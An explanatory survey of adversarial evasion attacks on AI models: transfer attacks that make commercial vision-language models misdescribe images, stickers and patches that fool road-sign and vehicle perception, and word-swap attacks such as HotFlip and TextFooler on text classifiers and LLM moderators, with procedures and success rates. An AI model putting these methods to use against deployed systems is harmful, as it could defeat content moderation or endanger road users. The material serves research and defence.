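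Attackers have avoided copying a whole commercial vision-language model by downloading a substitute for one small part of it, the image encoder. The model first passes a picture through this encoder, which turns it into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent its content. Public encoders such as CLIP do the same job. If a perturbation makes several public encoders produce the embedding of a different picture, it often has a similar effect on the commercial model's private encoder.

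*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced an attack of this kind, M-Attack, and reported success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The attacker chooses a source picture x and a target picture, and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise the average of cos( f(crop of x + δ), f(crop of target) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

Each f is one of the public encoders. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. At every step, the attack picks a new random crop of each picture so that the perturbation carries details of the target instead of a vague resemblance. The budget is 16 brightness levels, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

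Its successor, M-Attack-V2, appeared in February 2026 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), and a later revision tests it on newer models. The group found that consecutive crops of the source image gave almost perpendicular gradients even when they overlapped heavily, so each step of the original attack hardly reinforced the next. The encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch.

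M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. Zhao and colleagues show that for K crops the variance of the averaged gradient is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one crop and ρ is the average correlation between the crops' errors. With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 19% of the variance for one crop. The new version also replaces the random crops of the target with the target itself and two similar pictures, all only mildly altered, and uses four CLIP encoders with different patch sizes.

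The table gives success rates on 100 image pairs at a budget of 16/255. For the last column, the group added two public encoders of other types.

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 with two more encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
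| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 99% |

The GPT-6 figures are approximate. Zhao and colleagues report 76% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna in one comparison but 58% in another at the same budget. On 1,000 pairs, the rates for the three GPT-6 models were 53%, 52% and 61%, so "somewhat more than half" is a fair summary for the version with four encoders.

The attack succeeds much more often when it is allowed to change the picture more. With each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of pictures for the GPT-6 models, 69% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98% for Grok 4.7. At 4/255, the rates were 13% to 20% for the GPT-6 models, 20% for Gemini and 57% for Grok. The larger changes are sometimes visible. People who knew that some pictures had been altered spotted 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, and wrongly suspected 2% and 7% of the unaltered ones.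 Someone scrolling through listings would probably notice far fewer.

A lighter version of the attack, which averages two crops instead of ten, takes about 24 seconds per picture on one consumer graphics card. It sends nothing to the target until the picture is ready.

Ordinary processing of an image before it reaches the model may not stop the attack. After JPEG compression at quality 75, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o, 68% on Claude 3.7 and 82% on Gemini 2.5. Using a generative model to largely redraw the image cut all three rates to 8% or less. But Zhao and colleagues had not adapted the attack to this defence, and adaptive attacks have broken many other defences that clean the image first.

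### What counts as a wrong description

A description, unlike a classifier's label, can be partly right, so the success rates depend on the judge. In the usual test, the commercial model describes the altered picture, and a language model scores how similar this description is to a description of the target picture, from 0 to 1. The attack counts as successful if the score is 0.3 or above.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested how much this threshold matters. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of the source picture with grey squares, asks a vision-language model about each covered picture, and concentrates the perturbation in the areas that most affect the answers. One variant of the attack queries only Qwen3-VL, which anyone can download, and never contacts the target. It succeeded on 93% of pictures against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash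 and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The other version, which sends the target 121 requests per picture, reached 97%, 85% and 70%. With only 100 pictures per model, gains of four to six points could be due to chance. The extra requests also form a recognizable series of partly covered copies of one photograph, so an attacker who fears query monitoring has little reason to send them.

When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy applied stricter thresholds to the version with 121 requests, its success rates fell steeply.

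| Minimum similarity | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

They also asked three people to judge 300 answers from the version that never contacts the target. By majority vote, 77.7% of the answers matched the target, compared with 79.3% by the automatic score, and the two methods agreed on 93.7% of individual answers. The low threshold therefore seems reasonable for deciding whether a model has described roughly the wrong scene, but it is a weak test of the details. Each target had three keywords, and 78% to 91% of the descriptions contained at least one of them, but only 13% to 22% contained all three.

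How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A seller who only wants a marketplace's model to miss a banned item doesn't need the model to describe the chosen target accurately. Making a model report a particular false detail is much harder.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses an even looser test. It counts an attack as successful if CLIP rates the description as a worse match for the picture, and the attack doesn't have to produce any particular description. By that measure, its attack succeeded 67.71% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 67.46% on GPT-4o, but these rates can't be compared with the ones above.

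### Are newer models harder to fool?

Evidence from July 2026 suggests that the small GPT-5 models resist transferred examples better than their GPT-4.1 predecessors. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took photographs with matching captions, changed each photograph by at most 2/255, replaced one word of the caption, and asked the models whether the two still matched. The attack succeeded if the model answered "mismatch". Their strongest attack succeeded on 72.8% of attempts against GPT-4.1-nano and 72.4% against GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 34.6% against GPT-5-nano and 49.5% against GPT-5-mini.

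This is a weak test of how well the models process images. If the replaced word makes the caption false, "mismatch" is the right answer, and the comparison has no control with the altered caption and an untouched photograph. The group's tests on older models suggest that changing the caption causes most of the failures. In one test, examples made for one open model broke 8.3% of another's matches when only the photograph had changed, and 29.2% when only the caption had. Part of the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may come from how strictly each model judges a slightly wrong caption. The larger and newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also did no better than GPT-5-nano, with rates of 56.4% and 45.2% on a smaller sample.

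The small GPT-5 models may have gained some resistance to tiny changes, but GPT-5 had almost none to large ones. Zhao and colleagues found that at 16/255, the original M-Attack succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 93% at its highest. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of pictures against OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons. o3 sometimes flagged the altered area as uncertain, but its final answer usually still described the target.

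The GPT-6 models seem to be harder targets, since the same M-Attack succeeded on them only 24% to 40% of the time. The judge also changed, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which may have been stricter. But with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, the attack still succeeded 85% to 95% of the time on Claude, Grok and Gemini, so a stricter judge is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

By contrast, M-Attack's measured success rate on Claude rose from 9% of pictures for Sonnet 4.6, in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, to 85% for Sonnet 5.5, in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different target pictures, encoders and judges, so the increase may not be entirely due to the model. VISTA had already raised the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 64% without sending the model any requests, which suggests that much of Sonnet 4.6's apparent resistance came from a poor match between its encoder and the attackers'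 surrogates.

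## The stop sign with stickers: perturbations placed in the physical world

Someone who wants to fool the camera in a passing car can change only the objects in front of the lens and can't control the distance, angle or light, whereas a seller who uploads a file chooses every number in it. In 2017, researchers put a few stickers on a real stop sign, and two classifiers read it as a speed limit sign in most of the researchers' photographs and video frames. Cars have been much harder to fool than those classifiers, though one production car missed an altered stop sign on every test drive.

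The three-pixel cat shows why a tiny perturbation is easily lost. Changing each pixel by 3 levels lowers g to −0.006, just enough to change the label to "dog". If the attacker prints the altered picture and someone photographs it in light that is 5% brighter, all three values rise by 5%. Then g becomes 0.009, and the label is "cat" again. With a change of 8 levels per pixel, the label stays "dog" even in light 20% brighter. Real conditions also add blur, camera noise, slanted views and printing errors, so a perturbation usually has to be larger to work in the physical world.

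### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked two road-sign classifiers that they had built themselves and had white-box access to. One recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. The other used a German dataset, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and reached 95.7%.

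They searched for a perturbation δ that solves

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over pictures xᵢ of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\* )

The last term is the loss for the label the attacker wants, y\*, averaged over many pictures of the sign. Some were photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others were copies edited to change the cropping and brightness. Tᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign's position in each picture. M is a mask of ones and zeros that confines the changes to chosen parts of the sign, since an attacker can't repaint the background. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

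To place the mask, the group first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with an L1 penalty to concentrate the changes, and saw which areas affected the classifier most. They then put sticker-shaped masks over those areas and ran the search again. The results look like ordinary graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore.

For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the specific wrong label the attackers wanted.

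| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Intended label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering | American | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% | not reported |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | German | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

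The stickers' 100% success rate includes some narrow margins. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. The researchers also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it neatly. When they cropped more randomly, the success rate fell to 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one, although they still gave a wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

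### Optimising over many views

Averaging over views also works for solid objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called the general method expectation over transformation, the same technique that later defeated random cropping as a defence. Instead of one altered picture x′, the attacker considers everything the camera might make of it:

maximise the average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

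Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added noise. The distance is between the altered and original objects as the camera would capture them, measured in a colour space designed to match human perception.

For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface and t renders the object from a random viewpoint. Each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of points on the surface, plus a constant, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the surface colours. The group averaged over 40 views at each step. They allowed any rotation and light from half to twice the normal strength. They also allowed sizeable colour errors because their 3D printer reproduced colours badly.

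A 3D-printed turtle was designed so that an ImageNet classifier would label it a rifle. Of 100 photographs of the turtle, the classifier labeled 82 as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong object, and 2 as a turtle. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labeled that way in 59 photographs. Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle.

A wider range of views requires a larger perturbation, and the method does not guarantee that the perturbation will work for views outside that range. The method also fails if the range is too wide. For example, no perturbation can work under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

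### Patterns made once and used again

The turtle's surface pattern and the sign's stickers were each designed for one object. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single faint pattern, v, that changes the label a model gives to most pictures. Their method starts with v at zero and goes through a set of photographs. If adding v doesn't change a photograph's label, the method finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and trims v back to its size limit. It repeats this until v changes the labels of enough photographs in the set.

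Patterns computed from 10,000 photographs, and limited to changing each pixel value by 10 brightness levels, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new ImageNet pictures, depending on the network. A pattern made for one network, VGG-19, also changed between 54% and 74% of labels on five others. After a network was trained on such patterns, a new pattern computed for it still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%. Shuffling the photographs produces a different pattern each time, so a list of known patterns would be little use as a defence.

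A universal perturbation still has to reach every pixel exactly. In preliminary tests, Athalye and colleagues found that such patterns do not automatically survive rotation or rescaling. The adversarial patch, which Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced, drops the requirement that the change be faint. The attacker may put any colours into one small area, and optimises them over random pictures, positions, sizes and rotations:

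maximise the average over x, l and t of log P( target | A(p, x, l, t) )

A is the picture x with the patch p pasted at location l after transformation t. Brown and colleagues printed a patch made for "toaster" and laid it on a table beside a banana. The classification from one of the five networks they had optimised the patch against changed from banana, with 97% confidence, to toaster, with 99%. A picture of a real toaster worked much less well. They suggest that a classifier that must give one label to a whole scene learns to pick out the most striking object, and that the patch is more striking than any real object.

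| Type | Works across | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation for one picture | That picture | Every pixel value |
| Universal perturbation | Most pictures | Every pixel value |
| Stickers or surface made with expectation over transformation | Many views of one object | The object's surface |
| Adversarial patch | Many scenes and views | One spot in front of the camera |

Once someone has made a patch, anyone can download and print it without knowing any mathematics. A patch also exceeds the small L∞ budgets used in most adversarial training, because it changes a few pixels by as much as the brightness range allows. But it is less reliable against an unknown model. Brown and colleagues found that theirs fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

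### From a cropped sign to a whole car

A car needs a detector to find a sign in a street scene, draw a box around it and label it, because its camera doesn't supply neatly cropped pictures of signs. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as normal ones. Lu and colleagues argued that careful cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, while a detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern's position within them varies. The input to Eykholt and colleagues' classifiers was also only 32 by 32 pixels, so a few stickers covered much of the evidence.

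They added that nobody had yet made a physical object that fooled a detector. That was soon out of date, because Eykholt's group extended its attack to YOLO in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). Their wider point, that testing a component reveals little about how the whole vehicle will behave, has held up better.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed altered stop signs and filmed them along a road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator with software for tracking, planning and braking. The attacks hid the sign from the detectors up to 71.2% of the time on average, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

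The 71.2% is misleading because it averages nine distance bands, and in the five farthest, the detector could not detect an unaltered stop sign either. In the four nearest bands, the sign went undetected about 35% of the time with the attack and 24% without it. A car also keeps a detected sign in memory for a number of frames, so the attack has to hide the sign almost continuously before the car reaches its braking distance.

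The group then redesigned the attacks for that stretch of road, using the sizes at which an approaching camera sees the sign. Violations rose from zero to about 70% on average, and to 100% for one detector at 35 mph. The earlier attacks therefore failed largely because they weren't designed for that stretch. Older attacks didn't fail on every object, though. When a pedestrian wore a patterned T-shirt designed to hide the wearer from the detector, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%.

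Production cars are even harder to fool, because their models are secret. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four cars from best-selling brands and drove them past altered signs at 5 mph. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate model, three times each. These were driver-assistance systems, so an attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. Twenty-eight combinations never worked, and the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign function, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the papers that proposed the attacks.

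Three of the four cars stored signs for an unusually long time. After detecting a sign for one second, they still reacted to it when they passed its location a minute after the researchers had hidden it. This makes it harder to hide a real sign, because the attack has to work every time the car could detect it. If a car gets ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack has a 90% chance of working each time, the sign stays hidden throughout only 35% of the time. A fake sign only has to fool the car once, so even a 10% chance each time gives it a 65% chance of being accepted.

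The group considers this memory a major reason why the attacks failed, but its results are mixed. Every attack also failed on the car without this memory, while the car that missed the stop sign had it. The attacks' poor transfer from the surrogate models probably contributed at least as much to the failures.

Some newer driving systems use one network to plan a path directly from camera images. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a universal patch raised how often one such planner left an unsafe time to collision, from 4.9% of cases to 22.8%. The tests used recorded driving scenes, so they don't show whether a real car would crash.

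### Stripes and a red light

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described an attack that makes a system misjudge an object's distance rather than misclassify it. Many robots and vehicles judge depth with two cameras, by measuring how far each point shifts between the two images. Nearer objects shift more. If an object 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels and has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 25 pixels matches just as well, and the system may place the object at 8 metres.

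Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged that part of it was close enough to trigger braking. The weakness appeared in conventional algorithms as well as AI models, and an ordinary fence can cause it. The system misjudges distance without anyone needing a gradient, so the weakness is closely related to adversarial examples. Small patches may need more careful design. In *DepthVanish* (2025), the system still estimated 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres when the patch had a simple repeated pattern.

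NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, from January 2026, describes an attack on a model that might read a scene for a vehicle. The researchers gave PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model from Google, a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" They used projected gradient descent to raise the score of "go" relative to "stop". After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, but after eight, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1. The same method could make the model answer "eject".

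This was a white-box attack on a digital file. When the researchers confined the changes to a square meant to resemble a sticker, the attack depended on pixel-perfect placement, and they thought it unlikely to work in print without expectation over transformation. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues report in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* that vision-language models tuned for driving withstand unfamiliar attacks better than standard networks. That is encouraging, but an attack that uses the model's own gradient, as NVIDIA's did, is a harder test.

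### Authentic pictures of an altered scene

A person who puts stickers on a sign never touches the car's electronics. The camera records the stickers accurately. If it signed every frame cryptographically, all the signatures would be valid, because nobody changed a frame after the camera took it. If the model runs inside the car, the image may never cross a network. If the camera sends the image to a server, encryption protects the perturbation along with the rest of the image, and a filter that looks for known attack patterns receives an ordinary photograph.

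University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) reports that heat sources can also make thermal cameras miss real obstacles or detect false ones, without anyone hacking the device. In the online marketplace, a seller could print a patch, lay it beside a banned item and upload the photograph straight from the phone, so a check for edited pictures would find no editing.

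A designer can instead compare the model's answer with evidence the attacker has not altered, such as earlier frames, a radar reading or a map. Each helps only in some cases. For example, a map that lists a stop sign at a junction would expose an attack that hides the sign, but would help little against a fake sign at what looks like new roadworks.

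## TextFooler and the attacks on text classifiers

TextFooler, an attack from 2019, makes a text classifier give the wrong label by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. On sentences from film reviews, it cut the accuracy of BERT, then a state-of-the-art language model from Google, from 86.0% to 11.5%. A year later, another group found that many of the altered sentences had changed their meaning or contained new grammar mistakes. When the group required closer synonyms and correct grammar, the attack succeeded on about one sentence in ten.

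### Why the image methods don't carry over

Text has no equivalent of changing every pixel in an image by a level or two. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes language as discrete, constrained by meaning and highly sensitive to how a model splits it into tokens.

A text classifier has a gradient with respect to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, but the attacker can only submit words. Suppose a tiny model stores "good" as (0.60, 0.20) and "decent" as (0.45, 0.35), and the fast gradient sign method moves "good" to (0.59, 0.21). No word has those values, and the nearest one is still "good". Switching to another word requires a larger change, and the gradient at the starting point may poorly predict the effect of that change.

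Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts can always be told apart, so a valid perturbation can't be defined as one too small to see. They propose four possible requirements: the meaning stays the same, the grammar stays correct, few characters change, and readers don't suspect the text has been altered. Which of these apply depends on the attacker's purpose. For example, someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs good grammar, while someone sharing a pirated document doesn't mind if readers notice the changes.

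Limiting the number of changed words isn't enough either, because replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the true class.

### HotFlip: ranking swaps by gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient without taking small steps. Their target was a classifier that reads text letter by letter. It represents each character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the actual character's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing character a with character b changes two entries, so the estimated change in the loss J is

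∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

If the slope for "d" at the end of "mood" is −0.2 and the slope for "P" is 0.9 (invented numbers), changing "mood" to "mooP" should raise the loss by about 1.1. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single-character swaps. HotFlip ranks them all with one gradient calculation, so the attacker doesn't have to run the classifier on each one.

The estimate is approximate because it treats a whole swap as a tiny change. HotFlip therefore keeps the ten most promising altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each, adds another swap, and again keeps the best ten. It can also insert and delete characters.

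The classifier in the main experiment sorted news stories into four topics. It put a story about the South African township of Soweto under "World" with 57% confidence. After the change from "mood" to "mooP", it chose "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. When it could change up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the texts with at least 90% confidence.

People's median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49% on the original stories to 85.71% on the altered ones. Readers easily correct a misspelling, but this classifier builds its representation of a word from the letters. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the five nearest words in the classifier's representation included "moral" and "coral" but not "local".

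Adversarial training on such swaps cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. It also lowered the error rate on unaltered stories from 8.27% to 7.65%, whereas robust image classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than standard ones.

The same formula can rank word swaps, but the results were much weaker. To preserve the meaning, the group allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and it excluded very common words such as "the". With one or two swaps per sentence, the attack could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

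### TextFooler, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which swaps whole words and needs no gradient. The attacker only has to send texts to the classifier and see its scores. The attack works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the correct label's score falls. If a deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score. Rank the words by this total and leave out very common ones.
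2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 words with the most similar embeddings. The embeddings come from a set designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
3. Remove candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and use a separate model, a sentence encoder, to compare the result with the original. Remove candidates that fall below a similarity threshold.
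5. Ask the classifier to score the sentences that are left. If any of them gets the wrong label, choose the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the swap that lowers the correct label's score most, and go to the next word.

Here is how this might go for the review "A warm and funny film with a charming cast". All the scores in this example are invented. The classifier gives "positive" a score of 0.96, and the deletions produce this ranking:

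| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| funny | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| warm | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| cast | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The attack starts with "charming", and its candidate replacements are "delightful", "enchanting", "cute", "charm" and "seductive". The part-of-speech filter removes "charm", and the sentence-encoder check removes "seductive" because "a seductive cast" is too different from the original. The classifier's score for "positive" is 0.94 with "delightful", 0.88 with "enchanting" and 0.71 with "cute". The attack keeps "cute" because it gives the lowest score, but the label is still "positive", so it moves on to "funny".

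This time the scores are 0.80 for "hilarious", 0.58 for "amusing", 0.47 for "humorous" and 0.44 for "comical". The last two are below 0.5 and change the label. "Comical" lowers the score more, but the attack uses "humorous" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original by the encoder's measure. The classifier now labels "A warm and humorous film with a cute cast" as negative, though most people would still call it positive. The attack takes 17 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and seven for the candidates.

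Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of several collections. On single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words, or about three per sentence, and used an average of 166 queries per sentence. On full-length reviews from the film site IMDB, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a typical 215-word review, and used an average of 1,134 queries per review.

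The ranking in the first step matters a lot. When the group replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on the film-review sentences was still 68.3%.

The altered texts transferred poorly. Two other networks correctly classified 84.1% and 85.1% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT. An attacker therefore does much better with access to the target's own scores. To get those scores, the attacker has to send the target a long series of nearly identical reviews, as in the search attacks on image services.

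### Whether the altered text still means the same

Jin and colleagues asked human judges to assess 100 film-review sentences altered to fool an older type of network. The judges gave the altered and original sentences the same label 92% of the time. They rated the grammar of the altered sentences 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. The group also listed the kinds of mistake its attack makes. For example, it changed "one man shows the ransom money" to "one man testify the ransom money", because "testify" is a synonym of "show" in a different sense.

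Morris and colleagues found such mistakes to be common. For example, TextFooler changed a film's description from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then classified the review as negative instead of positive, and a person might well do the same. When people rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". In half of the examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

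The group then built a stricter version of TextFooler that used the same search but added the grammar checker. It also raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, the levels at which people tended to agree that the meaning was preserved. The table compares the two versions' attacks on BERT.

| | IMDB reviews | Yelp business reviews | Film-review sentences |
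|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, original version | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, stricter version | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), original version | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), stricter version | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |

Loose synonyms caused most of the difference. When Morris and colleagues removed only the grammar check from the stricter version, its success rate on film-review sentences rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. Removing only the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%. Ebrahimi and colleagues' 41 sentences had already provided some evidence of this in 2017.

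In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined human ratings of single word swaps with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. This kind of calculation becomes very strict when an attack changes many words. Even if three out of four swaps were fine, a review with 13 independent swaps would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one bad swap. But one bad swap in a 215-word review rarely changes whether the review reads as positive or negative.

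To count as evasion, an altered text must keep its true class, which is a weaker requirement than keeping its exact meaning. The best evidence that TextFooler's examples meet it is the 92% agreement in Jin and colleagues' test, though that test used only 100 sentences with two judges each. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks and concluded that they often failed to preserve the true class as well. The original success rates are therefore too high, but the stricter ones probably exclude some examples of real evasion.

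Morris and colleagues accept that some attackers need to meet fewer requirements. A spammer may not care about grammar, and can pick the one message in ten that works. Human readers are a bigger obstacle. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged over 3,000 texts, including examples from nine attacks, and recognised 60.3% of the adversarial ones as computer-altered. Their ability to spot altered text matters only if the marketplace sends doubtful listings to a moderator instead of leaving the decision to a classifier.

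Adversarial training gave conflicting results. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data, and BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random starts and found no significant change. Hauser and colleagues reported that training on similar data and adding a processing step after the classifier cut the attacks' success rates below 5%.

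Researchers are also trying to prove that no combination of allowed synonyms can change a label, as in *S-GBT* (2026). There are too many combinations to check one by one, because ten words with 50 synonyms each give more than 10¹⁷ versions of a sentence. As with image classifiers, a proof has to bound the effect of all the changes at once, and it covers only the allowed synonyms.

### Classifiers built from large language models

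Many developers now classify text by prompting a large language model instead of training a classifier. Word substitution still works on some of these models, but less often than on BERT, and the attacker needs feedback to choose the words.

A commercial model may return only a written answer, without the scores TextFooler relies on. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, instead asked the model how confident it was. For the film and news tasks, they asked for 20 guesses and a confidence rating for each, from "highest" to "lowest", and converted the answers into an approximate score. They then tried synonyms for up to five words and kept the swaps that lowered this score. The table gives the success rates on two small open models.

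| Task | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 19.73% | 17.94% |
| News topics | 30.74% | 38.33% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 45.67% | 39.26% |

The result in the last row is the least impressive, because both models answered only about 60% of the unaltered questions correctly, and guessing would get about half right. On film reviews, Llama's accuracy fell from 90.56% to 72.69%, a much smaller drop than TextFooler caused in BERT. Part of the difference may come from the attack, which chose its words at random and had to rely on rough scores.

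Word substitutions can still change a text's meaning. Llama changed its label for one film review to negative when "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women", which is no longer good English and may no longer be praise.

Small changes rarely work without feedback. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B against an older attack that uses typos, synonyms and paraphrases. It succeeded at most about 1% of the time on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. When a second language model rewrote the whole text and learned from each failure, the attack succeeded in roughly half of cases or more.

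Rewriting a whole message makes it even harder to tell whether its true class has stayed the same. Sultana and colleagues used the language model Llama to check that each rewrite was similar enough to the original, but it gave high scores to many texts that contained only fragments of the original. If a rewrite has removed the part that made a message spam, the classifier is right to let it through.

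An attacker can also prepare the text before querying the target model. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses several surrogate models to choose synonyms. It first replaces more words than its budget allows, then restores original words where doing so weakens the attack least. It sends the target a short list of candidates and counts as successful if any of them fools it. It did better than earlier transfer attacks in tests that included language models and text services from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud.

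Larger models aren't reliably safer. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) altered exam-style questions and found that the largest model in a family sometimes lost more accuracy than the smaller ones. Misspellings had little effect on these models, unlike on the classifier that HotFlip attacked, which read text letter by letter. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a model that scores answer quality and found that the middle size was generally the most robust.

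Accuracy on ordinary text is also a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate at moderating ordinary posts, but adding text in favor of the wrong label cut GPT-5.1's accuracy by about a quarter and Gemini's by nearly half.

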